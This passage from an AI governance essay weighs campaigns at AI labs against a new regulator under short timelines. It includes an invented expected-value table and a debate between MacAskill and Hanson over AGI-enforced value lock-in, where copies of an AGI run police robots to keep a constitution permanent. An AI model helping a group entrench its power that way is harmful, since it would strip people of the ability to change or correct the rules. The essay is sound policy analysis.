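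If timelines are short, the SAFE AI Act's start dates matter as much as its passage. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. Some people quoted in the debate think recursive self-improvement could arrive in the summer of 2027. If it does, the emergency power might be the only part of the law that matters.

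Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It suggests that people worried about AI probably have more influence over the leading projects now than they will later, because many of them work at or with the labs today, and a government or a Chinese company might be running those projects by 2045. But slower progress gives institutions more warning and more help from AI they can trust. This suggests working with the labs if full automation comes by 2027 and with public institutions if it takes until 2045.

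The note advises experts who can start work now on preventing an AI takeover to concentrate on the shorter timelines, and funders of that work to look closer to 2035. This advice rests partly on two researchers' separate estimates of how good the future would be if humans kept control. One judged it 29 per cent better with automation in 2035 than in 2027, and the other 54 per cent better. They admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so their reasoning is more useful than the numbers.

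### Could the next rules last for centuries?

Advanced AI might also make institutions last much longer. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a much stronger form of "early plasticity, later rigidity" than the one seen in the history of constitutions. Institutions have always changed because founders die, successors want other things, and rivals or new technologies upset their plans. MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work, could remove most of these causes.

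Suppose a dominant government wants to preserve a constitution permanently. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and puts the AGI in charge of military and police robots. It stores copies in several places so that no accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, officials reload the original to check that their goal hasn't changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two rival countries could protect a treaty in a similar way if each could verify what the other's military AI would obey.

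A group can start entrenching its power before it has this technology. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability, starts within ten years at over one in three.

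If MacAskill is right, the rules in force when such systems arrive could matter more than all later versions combined. That raises the value of getting a young regulator's rules right, and of having influence at the labs, since their staff would probably train the AI that enforced those rules.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier form of this argument, from MacAskill's 2022 book. He objects that living for ever does not keep anyone's values the same. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal, and old software stops working properly even though every copy is perfect. Immortality also does not let anyone take over the world, since many immortal rivals could go on competing. He thinks only a sudden leap by one AI system, often called "foom", could produce the lock-in MacAskill fears, and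 he doubts such a leap will happen.

MacAskill's 2025 essay gives a partial answer. Reloading the original AGI is a direct check on drifting values, a check that firms and cities lack. The essay also describes lock-in without a single ruler, where defence is so much easier than attack that every power keeps what it holds. A fast leap is harder to dismiss now that AI is speeding up its own development. However, METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twice the pace of a year earlier, which is still far from foom.

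Hanson's doubts about stability are harder to answer. An AGI would have to apply an old constitution to situations its founders never imagined, and two faithful copies might disagree. Escape velocity also requires success at every step. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of working, a government would have only a 59 per cent chance of getting through five. To reach escape velocity, it would have to become more secure at each step.

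Hanson also warns that a central power strong enough to stop harmful competition could itself freeze the world's values. This warning applies to any international AI regulator with the powers Barnett's plan needs. Its founders could easily add some protection at the start by setting a date on which members must vote to renew its powers.

### An invented comparison

A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how much the choice of target depends on time. A campaign's effect is the chance that it changes a rule, times the share of frontier development the rule governs, times the number of years the rule is expected to last.

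| | Lab | New body |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the rule | 1% | 5% |
| Share of frontier development governed | 30% | 12% (60% on paper, with a one-in-five chance of enforcement) |
| Half-life of the rule | 2 years | 15 years |
| When the rule starts | Now | In 2 years |

A half-life of two years means that the rule has an even chance of surviving two years, a one-in-four chance of surviving four, and so on. If h is the half-life and T is the number of years that count after the rule starts, then:

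- chance that the rule survives t years = 2^(−t/h)
- expected years in force = (h / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

With no time limit, the second bracket equals 1, and the rule lasts h / ln 2 years on average, or about 1.44 times its half-life. This average is 2.9 years for the lab and 21.6 years for the new body. The lab campaign scores 0.01 × 0.30 × 2.9, or about 0.0087, and the new-body campaign scores 0.05 × 0.12 × 21.6, or about 0.130. A score of 1 represents a full year of the rule across all frontier development, so the lab campaign is equivalent to about 3 days of that and the new-body campaign to about 47 days.

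| Years from now that count | Lab | New body | New body compared with lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0043 | 0 | Nothing |
| 3 | 0.0056 | 0.0059 | About equal |
| 5 | 0.0071 | 0.0168 | 2.4 times |
| 10 | 0.0084 | 0.0401 | 4.8 times |
| No limit | 0.0087 | 0.130 | 15 times |

With no time limit, the result depends mostly on the half-lives. The new body would still tie with the lab if its rules had a half-life of only one year, or if the chance of enforcement were about 1.3 per cent instead of 20. With a three-year limit, the body's half-life hardly matters, because its rule is in force for only one year, but the start date matters a great deal. The body would score 0.0087, about 55 per cent more than the lab, if the rule began after 18 months, and 0.0030, roughly half the lab's score, if it began after two and a half years.

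Nobody knows how many years count, so the choice of target depends on how sure someone is that time is short. Suppose that either only the next two years count or there is no limit. The lab is then the better target only for someone at least 97 per cent sure of the two-year limit. If the possibilities are two years and five years, 69 per cent is enough. These figures treat every year as equally valuable, but the months just before recursive self-improvement might be worth far more than an ordinary year, which would favour whichever rule was in force then.

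The evidence informs some inputs much better than others. The bills give a fair idea of when a new rule might start. Two broken promises, Anthropic's after 29 months and Google's after about 80, give a little support for the lab's half-life, but two years may be too pessimistic. With a half-life of four years, the lab would win the three-year comparison by 0.0070 to 0.0059. There is much less evidence for the new body's 15 years. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, while American brokers' associations have kept their legal role since 1938. The chances of success, 1 and 5 per cent, are close to guesses, and so is the chance of enforcement, because the strongest powers over frontier models are either months old or not yet in effect.

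### Work on one target can help the other

The calculation treats the two campaigns as rivals, but each can change the other's odds. Legislators based the first frontier AI laws partly on safety policies that labs had already tried. Suppose that persuading a lab's staff to publicly support a bill raised the new body's chance of success from 5 to 6 per cent. With no time limit, the extra point would be worth 0.026, three times what the lab campaign achieves directly. Labs can also lower those odds. Hashim judged that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would arguably have made a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

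Laws can also change what employees can win. Hashim and colleagues quote a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun reporting that some of Anthropic's staff had asked whether the company should stop training better frontier models, even with no guarantee that OpenAI would do the same. Dario Amodei rejected the idea, told them to stop listening to outside activists, and said Anthropic could pace itself without hurting its own interests.

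A law that also bound OpenAI and Google would make that reply much weaker, because employees could then ask for a slowdown without asking their company to lose the race. Legal protection for whistleblowers and an on-site government inspector would also make it safer to raise a concern. A weak law might instead make concerns easier to dismiss, since a manager could tell an employee who wanted a stricter test that the company already did everything the law required.
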